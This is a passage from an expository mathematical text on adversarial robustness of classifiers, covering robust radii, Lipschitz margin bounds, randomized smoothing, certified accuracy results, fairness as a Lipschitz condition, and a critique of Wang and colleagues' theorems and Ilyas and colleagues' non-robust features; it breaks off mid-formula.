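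Variable-radius robustness therefore depends only on the open sets. A classifier is robust in this sense under ℓ2 if and only if it is under ℓ∞, although the radii can differ by a factor of up to 28 on a 784-pixel digit. Pichler and Tagliaferri define robustness at a point without using a distance, by requiring the label to hold throughout some open set around the point. Like Hornischer, they treat "robustly" as an operator in modal logic.

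Fixed-radius robustness corresponds to a stronger property, the Lipschitz condition. A function satisfies this condition with constant L if it never stretches a distance by more than a factor of L. Two inputs with different labels have outputs at distance 1, so the condition becomes 1 ≤ L · d(x, x'), which means that the inputs are at least 1/L apart. A classifier therefore satisfies the Lipschitz condition with L = 1/ε exactly when every robust radius is at least ε. In the square with the wide gap, ε is 0.2 and L is 5. A classifier with more than one label can be Lipschitz if there is a gap between the classes, although Brau and colleagues say that none can be. Their claim is true if the inputs form a connected set, such as the set of all lists of n real numbers.

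If only one label has to be robust, continuity of the underlying network is enough. Hornischer considers a network that computes the probability that a picture shows a stop sign and answers "yes" above 0.9. If the probability is a continuous function of the pixels, the pictures labelled "yes" form an open set, so each has a positive robust radius. This holds for any such network, however badly trained. Hornischer concludes that letting the radius vary from picture to picture makes the notion of robustness too weak when it is used with the ordinary topology on pixels.

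### Digital inputs

Continuity is an even weaker condition on stored pictures. Two different pictures with 256 levels per pixel are at least 1/255 apart in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞, so the open ball of radius 1/255 around a picture contains only that picture, and the label is constant on it. Every classifier is therefore continuous, including one whose labels were chosen at random, and has fixed-radius robustness with ε = 1/255.

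A useful requirement must specify a radius larger than this. As Hornischer observes, a robust radius below computer precision has no practical use. The noise that made a digit classifier fail in the earlier example changed each pixel by up to 0.07, or almost 18 grey levels, so ruling out such a failure for a given picture takes an ℓ∞ radius of more than 0.07.

Under a pseudometric, continuity still restricts how digital pictures can be labelled, but only by requiring different pictures at distance zero to share a label. There are finitely many pictures, so there is a smallest nonzero distance, and any ball with a smaller radius contains only pictures at distance zero from its centre.

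### The margin bound

Testing every picture within a given distance is out of the question, since a digit of 784 pixels has 3 to the power 784 variants in which each pixel moves by at most one grey level. For many classifiers, a short calculation gives a guarantee instead. These classifiers compute a score Fᵢ(x) for each class i and output the class with the highest score. The labels jump, but the scores change gradually. Suppose each score has Lipschitz constant L,

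|Fᵢ(x) − Fᵢ(x')| ≤ L · d(x, x'),

and that at x the top score leads every other by at least m. If x' is at distance r from x, the top score has fallen by at most Lr and any other has risen by at most Lr. The lead is still at least m − 2Lr, which is positive as long as

r < m / (2L).

So R(x) ≥ m/(2L). For example, suppose the top two scores are 2.0 and 0.8, so m = 1.2, and each score changes by at most L = 2 per unit of distance. Then the label cannot change at any distance less than 0.3. At distance 0.25, the first score is at least 1.5 and the second is at most 1.3. At distance 0.3, the two could tie at 1.4.

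The argument works for any pseudometric for which the scores satisfy the Lipschitz condition. Brau and colleagues mention work on text where distance is the number of edits, so the guarantee covers a certain number of inserted, deleted or replaced characters.

If L bounds the ℓ2 change of the whole list of scores, not just the change of each score, the guaranteed distance increases to m/(√2 L). The smallest change that closes a gap of m lowers one score by m/2 and raises the other by m/2, which moves the list by m/√2. In the example, the guaranteed distance rises from 0.3 to 0.42.

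A large lead m guarantees little unless L is small, because multiplying all scores by ten multiplies both m and L by ten and leaves the bound unchanged. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one photograph from CIFAR-10. An ordinary network had a lead of 10.2, but changing the image by an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07 removed it. A network with L = 1 guaranteed that the label would stay the same within a distance of about 0.24, which corresponds to a lead of only 0.34.

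A good value for L is hard to find. The Lipschitz constant of a network is at most the product of the constants of its layers, but this product can be far too high. Ten layers with constant 2 give L = 1,024, and a lead of 1.2 then guarantees a stable label only within a distance of 0.0006. Researchers therefore build networks in which every layer has constant 1, mostly by using orthogonal matrices, which preserve ℓ2 distances, and train them to produce large leads. Attention layers, the core of language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Brau and colleagues know of no network with such layers that has guarantees comparable to those of image networks without them.

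Randomized smoothing applies the same bound to a network whose L is unknown. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an input and returns the most frequent label. The score for label i is Φ⁻¹(pᵢ(x)), where pᵢ(x) is the probability of label i under this noise and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. This score has Lipschitz constant 1/σ in ℓ2 for any network. If σ = 0.5, then L = 2. If the two most likely labels have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, their scores are 1.28 and −1.28, and the bound guarantees that the returned label stays the same within a distance of 2.56/4 = 0.64. In practice, one estimates the probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee holds with high confidence but not with certainty.

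### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly and whose label provably does not change within distance ε. The same ε applies to every input, but not every input has to meet it, so those near a boundary between classes count as failures.

The table gives ℓ2 results for two recent Lipschitz-constrained networks, BRONet and LipNeXt. BRONet comes from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025). LipNeXt (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses simple shifts of the image features instead of the usual convolutions and has up to two billion parameters. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, ImageNet contains larger ones in 1,000 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

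| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | BRONet | LipNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 70.6% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | 36/255 | 78.3% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | 72/255 | 67.4% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | 108/255 | 54.5% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 40.2% | 44.1% |
| CIFAR-100, with generated training images | 36/255 | 49.1% | 55.2% |
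| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 29.0% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 37.6% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | – | 22.4% |

These radii are small. Raising all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 photograph by one level out of 255 moves it an ℓ2 distance of 0.217, which is more than a radius of 36/255, or 0.141. On ImageNet, the LipNeXt network trained for radius 1 labelled 41.0% of the photographs correctly, and a little over half of those labels came with a guarantee.

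Guarantees in ℓ2 also imply little about robustness to larger changes in ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10, attacks that could change every colour value by up to 8/255 reduced BRONet's accuracy to 21.0%. Networks trained for ℓ∞ have a certified accuracy of 35.3% at that radius, although they label only about half of the unaltered photographs correctly.

All these guarantees assume that the program computes L correctly. One common procedure, the power method, approaches a layer's constant from below, so stopping early gives too small a value. If the true L is 2 and the program uses 1.5, a lead of 1.2 appears to guarantee a radius of 0.4 instead of 0.3. Brau and colleagues describe Tobler and colleagues' audit of the program behind GloRo, an earlier method. The auditors built a network that the program certified on 98.42% of test digits at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, then found adversarial examples within that radius.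 Rounding errors add to the problem, and LipNeXt trains in reduced precision.

### Which definitions imply which

Researchers who try to prove that a network is robust have used several definitions, some about labels and some about scores. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, set four of them side by side. Each concerns a known input x̂ with true label y, and each states what must hold for all x with |x − x̂| ≤ ε:

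- Classification robustness: y has the highest score at x.
- Strong classification robustness: the score of y at x is above a threshold η.
- Standard robustness: ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ, where f is now the list of scores.
- Lipschitz robustness: ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L |x − x̂|.

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = Lε, because |x − x̂| is at most ε. The converse fails for a score equal to the square root of |x − x̂|, which changes by at most √ε but exceeds any fixed multiple of the distance when x is close enough to x̂. Ordinary feed-forward networks do not behave like this because each has a finite Lipschitz constant, but that constant may be larger than the chosen L. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) relies on the same implication when it tests a controller against standard robustness, since any counterexample to standard robustness also violates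 the Lipschitz condition, though the reverse need not hold.

Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if the scores are probabilities and η is above 0.5, since no other class can then have a higher probability than the true class. With η = 0.4 the implication fails, because the true class could have probability 0.42 and another class 0.5.

In general, no property in one pair implies a property in the other. Standard and Lipschitz robustness compare the network's outputs near x̂ with its output at x̂, so a network that misclassifies x̂ can satisfy both. Conversely, the true class can keep the highest score while that score rises from 0.6 to 0.99, which violates standard robustness when δ is small. If the network classifies x̂ correctly with a lead of m over the next-highest score, and no score changes by m/2 or more, the margin bound guarantees classification robustness.

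Casadio and colleagues trained small networks on pictures of clothing and traffic signs and checked them against the definitions with Marabou, a program that can prove such properties. On clothing, the network trained for Lipschitz robustness satisfied standard robustness on 100% of test pictures but classification robustness on only 34%. The other networks satisfied classification robustness on at most 2%. Training for Lipschitz robustness therefore helped, even though no network satisfied it on any picture. Testing only random points near the inputs would have made the networks look much more robust, because those points satisfied standard robustness in 100% of cases and strong classification robustness in more than 98%.

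All four definitions compare each input x only with x̂, not with other inputs. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* gives an extreme example, a function that equals x when x is rational and 0 otherwise. It satisfies the Lipschitz condition at 0 with L = 1 but is discontinuous at every other point.

### Similar people, similar treatment

A Lipschitz condition on all pairs of inputs appeared earlier in work on discrimination. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, consider a classifier M that assigns each person x a probability distribution M(x) over outcomes, such as receiving or not receiving a loan. They call it fair if

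D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for all people x and y,

where d measures how different two people are for the task at hand and D measures the difference between distributions. One choice for D is the total variation distance, which for two outcomes is the difference in the probability of either. Two applicants at distance 0.1 may then have approval probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, but not 0.5 and 0.7. If d puts two applicants at distance zero, for instance because they differ only in where they live, their probabilities must be equal.

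For a deterministic classifier, the total variation distance between two outputs is always 0 or 1, so the condition requires people with different outcomes to be at least 1 apart. This is fixed-radius robustness with ε = 1. A randomized classifier can instead change its output probabilities gradually. In the toy example, a classifier that outputs "5" with probability s satisfies the condition for the distance |s − s'|, even though the shapes form a connected segment.

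Dwork and colleagues require only that d be non-negative, symmetric and zero between a person and themselves. They can drop the triangle inequality because D satisfies it, so the difference in treatment between x and z cannot exceed d(x, y) + d(y, z), even if d(x, z) is larger.

A classifier that treats everyone alike always meets the condition, so Dwork and colleagues minimise the expected loss among all classifiers that meet it. For a finite group of people, this is a linear program, which can be solved efficiently. Suppose a bank wants to approve x and reject y, each wrong outcome has a loss of 1, and d(x, y) = 0.2. Making x's approval probability 0.2 higher than y's, the most the condition allows, gives an average expected loss of 0.4 per person, compared with 0.5 for treating both alike.

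Total variation never exceeds 1, so d has to be scaled to run from nearly 0 for similar people to nearly 1 for very dissimilar ones. Dwork and colleagues call this a weakness and suggest that a distance based on ratios, which has no upper limit, may be a better choice for D. The ratio-based distance also limits relative differences more tightly. When d = 0.1, total variation allows one applicant a 0.1% chance of approval and another a 10% chance, which is a hundred times higher. Under the ratio-based distance, their chances can differ by a factor of at most eᵈ, or about 1.11.

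How well the condition works depends on the distance. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might propose the distance and that it should be public. They name its availability as one of the hardest parts of their approach. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) gives a later version of the condition that allows a small extra difference τ in treatment, so even people at distance zero may be treated slightly differently.

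### Robust maps on closed sets

Some systems call for a definition that starts from sets of inputs. An engineer may know only that a machine's state lies in some set C and want to know which states it can reach from there. Bennett and Farjudian (2026), in *Robustness Analysis via Horofunction Compactification*, work with closed sets, because measurements of finite precision cannot tell a set from its closure. They build on a definition by Moggi and colleagues. Let f be a map from closed sets to closed sets that is monotone, meaning that a larger input set never gives a smaller output set. Write C_δ for the closure of the set of points less than δ from C. The map is robust at C if

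for all ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that f(C_δ) lies inside f(C)_ε.

In other words, a small enough uncertainty about the input adds little to the output.

Both kinds of robustness for classifiers are special cases of robustness at a set. Let f(C) be the set of labels that a classifier gives to the inputs in C, and set ε = 1/2, so that f(C)_ε contains no new labels. Robustness at the one-point set {x} means that x has a positive robust radius. Robustness at every closed set is stronger than robustness at every point. In the square without the line s = 0.5, the 3s form a closed set, but enlarging it by any δ > 0 adds some 5s. With finitely many labels, robustness at every closed set is equivalent to fixed-radius robustness.

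Bennett and Farjudian point out that the notion is trivial on discrete spaces, where every monotone map is robust. For stored pictures, C_δ equals C whenever δ is below 1/255, so the output does not grow. As with continuity, the definition needs a numerical radius to restrict how a map treats digital inputs.

Their own contribution concerns the opposite extreme, spaces with infinitely many dimensions, such as spaces of signals. On a compact space, the robust maps are exactly those that are continuous in the Scott topology, which computer scientists use to describe what a program can approximate step by step. Infinite-dimensional spaces are not compact, and there the two notions can differ. Bennett and Farjudian place such a space inside a compact one by replacing each point z with the function

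h_z(x) = d(x, z) − d(x₀, z),

where x₀ is a fixed reference point, and then adding the limits of these functions. On the real line with x₀ = 0, h_z(x) approaches −x as z grows without bound and x as z falls without bound, so the construction adds one new point at each end. It works for many spaces in which a countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point, including the sequence versions of the ℓp spaces for p strictly between 1 and infinity.

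Mapping z to h_z at most doubles distances, because moving z changes each of the two terms by no more than the distance moved. This Lipschitz bound ensures that the induced map from closed sets in the original space to closed sets in the compact space is robust. A Scott-continuous approximation on the compact space therefore yields a robust approximation on the original space, though it can be less precise than the map it approximates.

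## Comparing the classifier's similarity with the oracle's

The size of a robust radius depends on whose distance we use, since a classifier may respond to a background that a person ignores. Wang and colleagues give the classifier and the oracle separate distances and ask what relation between them rules out adversarial examples. Their central idea is that a classifier becomes vulnerable by relying on features the oracle ignores. Several of their theorems are wrong as stated, but a weaker form of this idea holds.

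### Two deciders, two distances

The classifier and the oracle each have two parts, a feature map and a decision rule that turns the features into a label. The classifier is f₁ = c₁ ∘ g₁, where g₁ is the feature map and c₁ is the decision rule (the last layer of a neural network). The oracle is f₂ = c₂ ∘ g₂. To support this split for human vision, Wang and colleagues cite neuroscientists who describe object recognition as a series of transformations of the signal from the retina, after which a simple rule can identify the object.

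A distance between features gives a pseudometric on inputs, written d₁ for the classifier and d₂ for the oracle. The phrase "counts as similar", which the definition of an adversarial example left open, now means d₂(x, x') < δ₂ for some threshold δ₂. Nobody can write down d₂ for a human annotator, so most attacks on image classifiers use an ℓp distance instead.

Wang and colleagues call a classifier strong-robust, for a threshold δ₂ and a tolerance η, if

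P( f₁(x) = f₁(x') | f₂(x) = f₂(x') and d₂(x, x') < δ₂ ) > 1 − η.

In other words, when the oracle finds a random pair of inputs similar and gives them the same label, the classifier must also give them the same label with probability above 1 − η, though that label need not be correct.

Most of the results assume that the classifier is continuous almost everywhere, which means that, outside a set of inputs with probability zero, every input has some positive robust radius under d₁. Under this assumption, Wang and colleagues state four results:

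- Theorem 4.2: if the two feature spaces are topologically equivalent, f₁ is strong-robust. (Two spaces are topologically equivalent if a continuous one-to-one correspondence with a continuous inverse links them.)
- Theorem 4.4: f₁ is strong-robust if and only if the topology of d₁ is finer than that of d₂.
- Corollary 5.1: if the classifier extracts all the oracle's features and at least one more, and both distances come from norms, f₁ is not strong-robust.
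- Corollary 5.2: if both use the same feature space and both distances come from norms, f₁ is strong-robust, whichever norms they are.

From these they derive four cases. A feature is necessary if the oracle uses it.

| Features the classifier extracts | Strong-robust | Can be accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Some unnecessary ones, with some necessary ones missing | No | No |
| All necessary ones and some unnecessary ones | No | Yes |
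| Exactly the necessary ones | Yes | Yes |
| Only necessary ones, with some missing | Yes | No |

### A background that flips the label

In the square of shapes and backgrounds, let the oracle answer "5" when s > 0.5 and "3" otherwise. Let the classifier answer "5" when

0.9s + 0.3b > 0.6.

The picture (0.6, 0.5) scores 0.54 + 0.15 = 0.69, so the classifier correctly answers "5". Darkening the background to black gives (0.6, 0), which scores 0.54, and the answer changes to "3". The shape is the same, so the oracle's distance between the two pictures is zero. Changing the background can flip the classifier's answer for every shape between 1/3 and 2/3, and for no others.

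This classifier can still make no errors in a test. Suppose the background matches the shape, b = s, in every picture anyone has collected. The score is then 1.2s, which exceeds 0.6 exactly when s > 0.5, so the classifier labels all of these pictures correctly. The picture (0.6, 0) is not among them. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states more generally that a classifier with the lowest possible error can have adversarial examples only if the data leave parts of the input space uncovered.

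The last column of the table depends on the data in the same way. A classifier that looks only at the background and answers "5" when b > 0.5 also labels every picture with b = s correctly, even though it misses the one necessary feature, which should make accuracy impossible.

Besides the toy example, Wang and colleagues mention spam filters that count words printed too small for a reader to see. They also describe an attack by Xu and colleagues that evaded two classifiers of malicious PDF files in every case. Both classifiers relied on features unrelated to whether a file is malicious, such as whether it had a long comment section.

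### The direction of the comparison

Theorem 4.4 has the comparison backwards. Wang and colleagues explain "finer" by the condition

d₂(x, x') < δ₂ implies d₁(x, x') < δ₁,

so that inputs close for the oracle are also close for the classifier. This is the right condition for robustness. But if for each input and each δ₁ there is a δ₂ that satisfies it, the classifier's topology is the coarser one. Every d₁-ball then contains a d₂-ball around the same centre, so every set that is open under d₁ is also open under d₂.

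The error is in the proof. A finer classifier topology guarantees a small classifier ball inside each oracle ball, but the proof uses a classifier ball that contains the oracle ball. That ball may have to be so large that the classifier's label isn't constant on it. In the toy example, the classifier distance has the finer topology, so the theorem as worded would wrongly imply that the classifier above is strong-robust.

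The proof of Corollary 5.1 contains the opposite mistake, mentioned earlier, of taking fewer features to mean a finer topology. The two mistakes cancel, and replacing "finer" with "coarser" in both places makes the argument consistent.

Theorem 4.2 has a different gap, because it doesn't require the correspondence between the two feature spaces to match each input's features in one space with the same input's features in the other. Suppose the oracle uses only s and the classifier only b. Both feature spaces are then the interval from 0 to 1 with the ordinary distance, so they are topologically equivalent, but a change in b alone can flip the classifier's label without changing the feature the oracle uses. The theorem needs a correspondence h with h(g₁(x)) = g₂(x) for every input x. Corollary 5.2 needs the same condition, because two lists of n features can contain different features.

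### One radius for all inputs

Even with these corrections, the theorems do not imply the probability of exactly 1 that Wang and colleagues derive from them. Continuity almost everywhere gives each input its own radius, but the proofs assume a single radius δ₁ within which the label almost never changes. They in effect replace variable-radius robustness with fixed-radius robustness.

A threshold classifier shows the difference. Suppose inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the label changes at 1/2. The classifier is discontinuous only there, so it is continuous almost everywhere. Two random inputs are within 0.1 of each other with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. They are that close and on opposite sides of 1/2 with probability 0.1² = 0.01, so about 5.3% of close pairs receive different labels. For a positive radius r up to 1/2, the share is r/(2 − r), which shrinks with r but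 is never zero.

If the oracle has the same threshold as the classifier, these pairs have different true labels, so they don't count as adversarial examples under strong-robustness. But Wang and colleagues drop the requirement of equal true labels whenever the oracle is continuous almost everywhere, and then the pairs do count. If the oracle's threshold is elsewhere, say at 0.7, the pairs around 1/2 are adversarial examples with or without this requirement.

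Wang and colleagues also conclude that a classifier that is continuous almost everywhere is either strong-robust or not robust at all, because the probability in the definition must be 1 or 0. But this probability is 94.7% in the threshold example without the requirement of equal true labels, and it is also strictly between 0 and 1 for the classifier that uses the background. If two pictures have the same random shape and independent random backgrounds, with all quantities uniform between 0 and 1, that classifier gives them different labels one time in nine.

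Shrinking δ₂ can make the 5.3% in one example arbitrarily small, because only inputs near the threshold are at risk. It leaves the 11% in the other example unchanged, because those flips require no change of shape.

Topological equivalence has a similar problem with radii, even when the features correspond. Let the inputs be s = 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, all with the same true label. The oracle's distance is |s − s'|. The classifier uses the feature 1/s, so its distance is |1/s − 1/s'|, and it labels inputs by whether 1/s is odd or even. Under both distances, each input on its own forms an open set, so the topologies are the same. For the classifier, inputs with different labels are at least 1 apart. For the oracle, 1/10 and 1/11 are about 0.009 apart, and later neighbours are closer still, so no positive threshold δ₂ excludes all the label flips.

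Theorem 4.5 of the paper is sounder. It covers classifiers that are not continuous almost everywhere and adds the assumption that less than a fraction η of close pairs straddle the classifier's boundary. The proof works if "finer" is read as the displayed condition. Ordinary classifiers also have pairs that straddle the boundary, so this is the version to use for them.

### Extracting a feature and using it

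A classifier that labels every picture "3" is strong-robust whatever features it extracts, so it is a counterexample to Corollary 5.1, which states that no classifier that extracts an unnecessary feature is strong-robust. Wang and colleagues themselves give a constant classifier as a trivial example of strong-robustness, which contradicts the "only if" half of their Theorem 4.4. The proof of that half assumes that inputs far apart under d₁ must have different labels, which does not follow from continuity.

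*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) excludes the constant function by requiring a feature to vary significantly across the data. The corollary still fails under this requirement, because a classifier can extract both s and b, give b a weight of zero and answer "5" when s > 0.5. This classifier is as accurate as the oracle, and the extra feature does no harm.

The rule can even give the background some weight. If no allowed picture has a shape between 0.3 and 0.7, the classifier with score 0.9s + 0.3b labels every allowed picture correctly. A picture with s = 0.3 scores 0.57 with the brightest background, and one with s = 0.7 scores 0.63 with the darkest, so changing the background never moves an allowed picture across the threshold of 0.6. When Wang, Gao and Qi (2017) presented the work in the workshop track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, the abstract correctly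 stated only that one unnecessary feature "can" make a classifier not strong-robust.

An exact equivalence does hold for all the scores that could be built on the features, rather than for one classifier's labels. The classifier's topology is coarser than the oracle's if and only if every numerical score that is continuous under d₁ is also continuous under d₂. If it is coarser, every set that is open under d₁ is open under d₂, so scores that are continuous under d₁ remain continuous under d₂. For the converse, the score d₁(x, z) is continuous in z under d₁ for any fixed input x, so by assumption it is also continuous under d₂. The ball of inputs z with d₁(x, z) < r is therefore open under d₂ for every r. Every set that is open under d₁ is a union of such balls, so it is also open under d₂.

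The topological condition describes which scores a feature map makes possible. If the condition fails, some score that is continuous in the features changes abruptly under the oracle's pseudometric, but a given classifier may not use that score.

A guarantee with a radius requires a bound on the distances. If d₁ ≤ K · d₂ for some constant K, a score with Lipschitz constant L under d₁ has Lipschitz constant LK under d₂. The margin bound then gives a robust radius of at least m/(2LK) in the oracle's distance. In the toy example, no K works because d₂ can be zero while d₁ is 0.5.

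### How much the norm matters

Wang and colleagues summarise Corollary 5.2 as "norm doesn't matter". For the same features, the norm doesn't affect which sets are open, but it does affect the size of a robust radius. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms can differ by a factor of √n, where n is the number of values in the input. This factor is 28 for a digit image and about 388 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph, which has 150,528 values.

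Suppose a classifier's label for an image stays the same under all ℓ2 changes below 1. The inequality ℓ2 ≤ 388 · ℓ∞ then guarantees a stable label only for ℓ∞ changes below 0.0026, less than one of the 255 steps between black and white. An ℓ2 guarantee would need a radius of about 12.2 to cover all ℓ∞ changes up to 8/255, a common standard for the smaller CIFAR-10 photographs.

Wang and colleagues also suggest, based on the corollary, that switching to a different norm may not make a model more robust. This does not follow at a fixed threshold, because a factor of 388 can determine whether the classifier is robust to the changes a person would overlook.

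### Random and adversarial directions

Wang and colleagues could not write down d₁ for a neural network, so they studied it by experiment. They raised or lowered every pixel value in a test picture by the same number of levels on the scale from 0 to 255. They chose the directions either at random or with the fast gradient sign method, which moves each value in the direction that increases the network's error. Apart from values that reach the end of the scale, the two kinds of change have the same size under every ℓp distance, but the networks' accuracies differed sharply between them.

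| Network and pictures | Unchanged | Random, 10 levels | Adversarial, 1 level | Adversarial, 10 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200-layer residual network, ImageNet | 94.1% | 92.9% | 58.3% | 38.5% |
| Residual network, CIFAR-10 | 94.3% | 94.3% | 92.9% | 29.6% |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 85.3% | 25.3% |
| VGG network, CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 93.8% | 78.1% | 20.9% |

They interpret the gap geometrically. A ball in the network's own distance corresponds to an ellipsoid in pixel space that is long in most directions and very thin in a few. A random change almost always points along the long directions, while an attack finds the thin ones. They suppose that the corresponding ellipsoid for a person has no very thin directions. The experiments support the description of the networks but did not test the supposition about people.

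They then tried to remove the thin directions with what they called Siamese training. Two copies of a network with shared weights process a picture and a slightly noisy version of it, and training penalises the ℓ2 distance between the two lists of features. This is meant to make inputs that are close for the oracle close for the classifier too, using small random noise as a proxy for the oracle's notion of closeness.

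On CIFAR-10, Siamese training raised a VGG network's accuracy under a 10-level attack from 20.9% to 66.0%, without lowering its accuracy on unchanged pictures. Stability training, which penalises differences in the output probabilities instead of the features, brought no gain (20.3%). On handwritten digits, the differences were small. Under the same attack, the original network scored 91.5%, Siamese training 92.8%, stability training 93.3%, and adversarial training, which adds attacked pictures to the training data, 95.6%.

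Wang and colleagues also proposed a summary measure, the average distance from a test picture to its nearest adversarial example, with a cap for pictures that have none within the threshold. On CIFAR-10, Siamese training raised this average from 4.98 to 8.93 levels out of a maximum of 11.

These figures are from 2016 and probably overstate the gain, because the fast gradient sign method takes only one step, while stronger attacks take many. The Siamese network scored 73.2% at an attack strength of 8 levels. A 2023 network trained specifically for robustness, among the most robust known for this dataset, scores 71.1% at the same strength against AutoAttack, a much stronger set of attacks. Training with random noise alone is unlikely to have surpassed that network's robustness in 2016.

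### Features that predict but that people ignore

Wang and colleagues treat unnecessary features as a fault in feature selection. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that such features often carry information about the label, so a network trained only for accuracy tends to use them.

For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they define a feature as a numerical function f of the input, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning that the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker changes each input, within fixed limits, to make y · f as small as possible. In the pictures with b = s, the background is useful but not robustly useful, because an attacker who can repaint it can reverse the correlation.

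To test whether real pictures contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues took a training picture, of a dog for example, and chose another class, such as "cat". They altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then added it to a new training set with that label. To a person, the new set looks like almost unaltered pictures with wrong labels. The researchers trained new networks on this set and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures.

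| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row shows most clearly that what these networks learned came from changes people barely notice. If every dog is labeled "cat", the features a person would use consistently indicate the wrong label. A network that relied on them would score below 10% on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, which is worse than guessing.

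Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. For each training picture, they took an unrelated one and altered it until an adversarially trained network computed nearly the same features for both. A network trained in the ordinary way on the altered pictures had good accuracy and considerable robustness. When they matched the features of an ordinary network instead, the resulting network again had good accuracy but almost no robustness. The online reading list *Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* accepts that non-robust features exist and generalise, but expresses less confidence that the networks in this second experiment would withstand new attacks.

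### Two Gaussian classes

Ilyas and colleagues describe the mismatch precisely in a two-class model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and x follows a normal distribution with mean yμ and covariance matrix Σ. The most accurate classifier predicts the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. It measures a change v by the Mahalanobis distance √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), which divides each change by how much the data vary in that direction, while the attacker's limit is on the ℓ2 distance.

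For example, let μ = (1, 0.2), with standard deviations of 1 for the first feature and 0.1 for the second. The second feature separates the classes better because its means are two standard deviations from zero, compared with one for the first. The best classifier takes the sign of x₁ + 20x₂ and is right 98.7% of the time. At the class mean (1, 0.2), this sum is 5, and lowering x₂ by 0.25 brings it to zero. That change is 0.25 in ℓ2 distance but 2.5 in Mahalanobis distance. An attacker who can change inputs by up to 0.25 in ℓ2 distance can reduce the accuracy to about 50%.

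No classifier, linear or not, does better against this attacker than the one with weights Σ⁻¹(μ − z), where z is the shift within the attacker's limit that makes the classes hardest to tell apart. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) reproduces a proof of this. In the example, z is about (0.16, 0.19), which nearly cancels the second feature, and the weights become 0.84 and 0.98. This classifier is right 89% of the time on unaltered inputs and 80% under attack. It loses nearly ten points of ordinary accuracy and gains thirty points of robust accuracy. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, derive such classifiers for two and three Gaussian classes and find that the tradeoff grows when some classes are more common than others.

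Ilyas and colleagues study a related problem, in which the model learns μ and Σ by maximising the likelihood of the data. Their first theorem concerns an attacker who pays a price C times the squared length of each change. (The theorem as printed omits the square, without which the attacker would gain by moving infinitely far.) The attack raises the loss by

tr[(I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)²] − n,

where n is the number of features and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a given total variance, this is smallest when all variances are equal, which is when Mahalanobis and ℓ2 distances agree up to scale. With C = 200, the variances 1 and 0.01 from the example give 3.01, and two equal variances with the same total give 0.04. The loss measures how improbable the altered input becomes for its class, so it is a measure of sensitivity and does not count changed labels.

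Their second theorem describes what training against an attacker does. The learned means stay the same, and the covariance becomes

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √((1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ²),

where λ falls as the attacker's limit grows. (The formula solves a slightly relaxed version of the problem.) For very large λ, Σᵣ equals Σ. With λ = 10, the variances 1 and 0.01 become 1.19 and 0.14, and the weight of the second feature relative to the first drops from 20 to 1.7. The learned distance is a blend of the data's own distance and ℓ2. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that robust training acts as a prior, steering the model away from features whose distance is very different from the attacker's.

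### Later tests

In the experiment with wrong labels, the small alterations might have carried some features that people do use, which would then be correlated with the new labels. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it can account for a small part of the accuracy when the new class is random. It cannot explain the result with fixed classes, where robust features reduce accuracy.

Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful about ordinary pictures. These examples do not exploit predictive features, so such features are only one cause of vulnerability. Adversarial examples made for one network tend to fool others, which is called transfer. Wang and colleagues and Ilyas and colleagues both propose that transfer occurs because separately trained networks pick up similar features that people ignore. Nakkiran's examples fit this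 explanation, since they also fail to fool other networks. To test the explanation, Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the wrongly labelled pictures. The types that learned most from these pictures were also the ones that ordinary adversarial examples fooled most often.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure the mismatch across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. For each class they started from random noise and adjusted it until the network gave the class a probability above 0.9. They then computed the participation ratio of the resulting pictures,

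(λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²),

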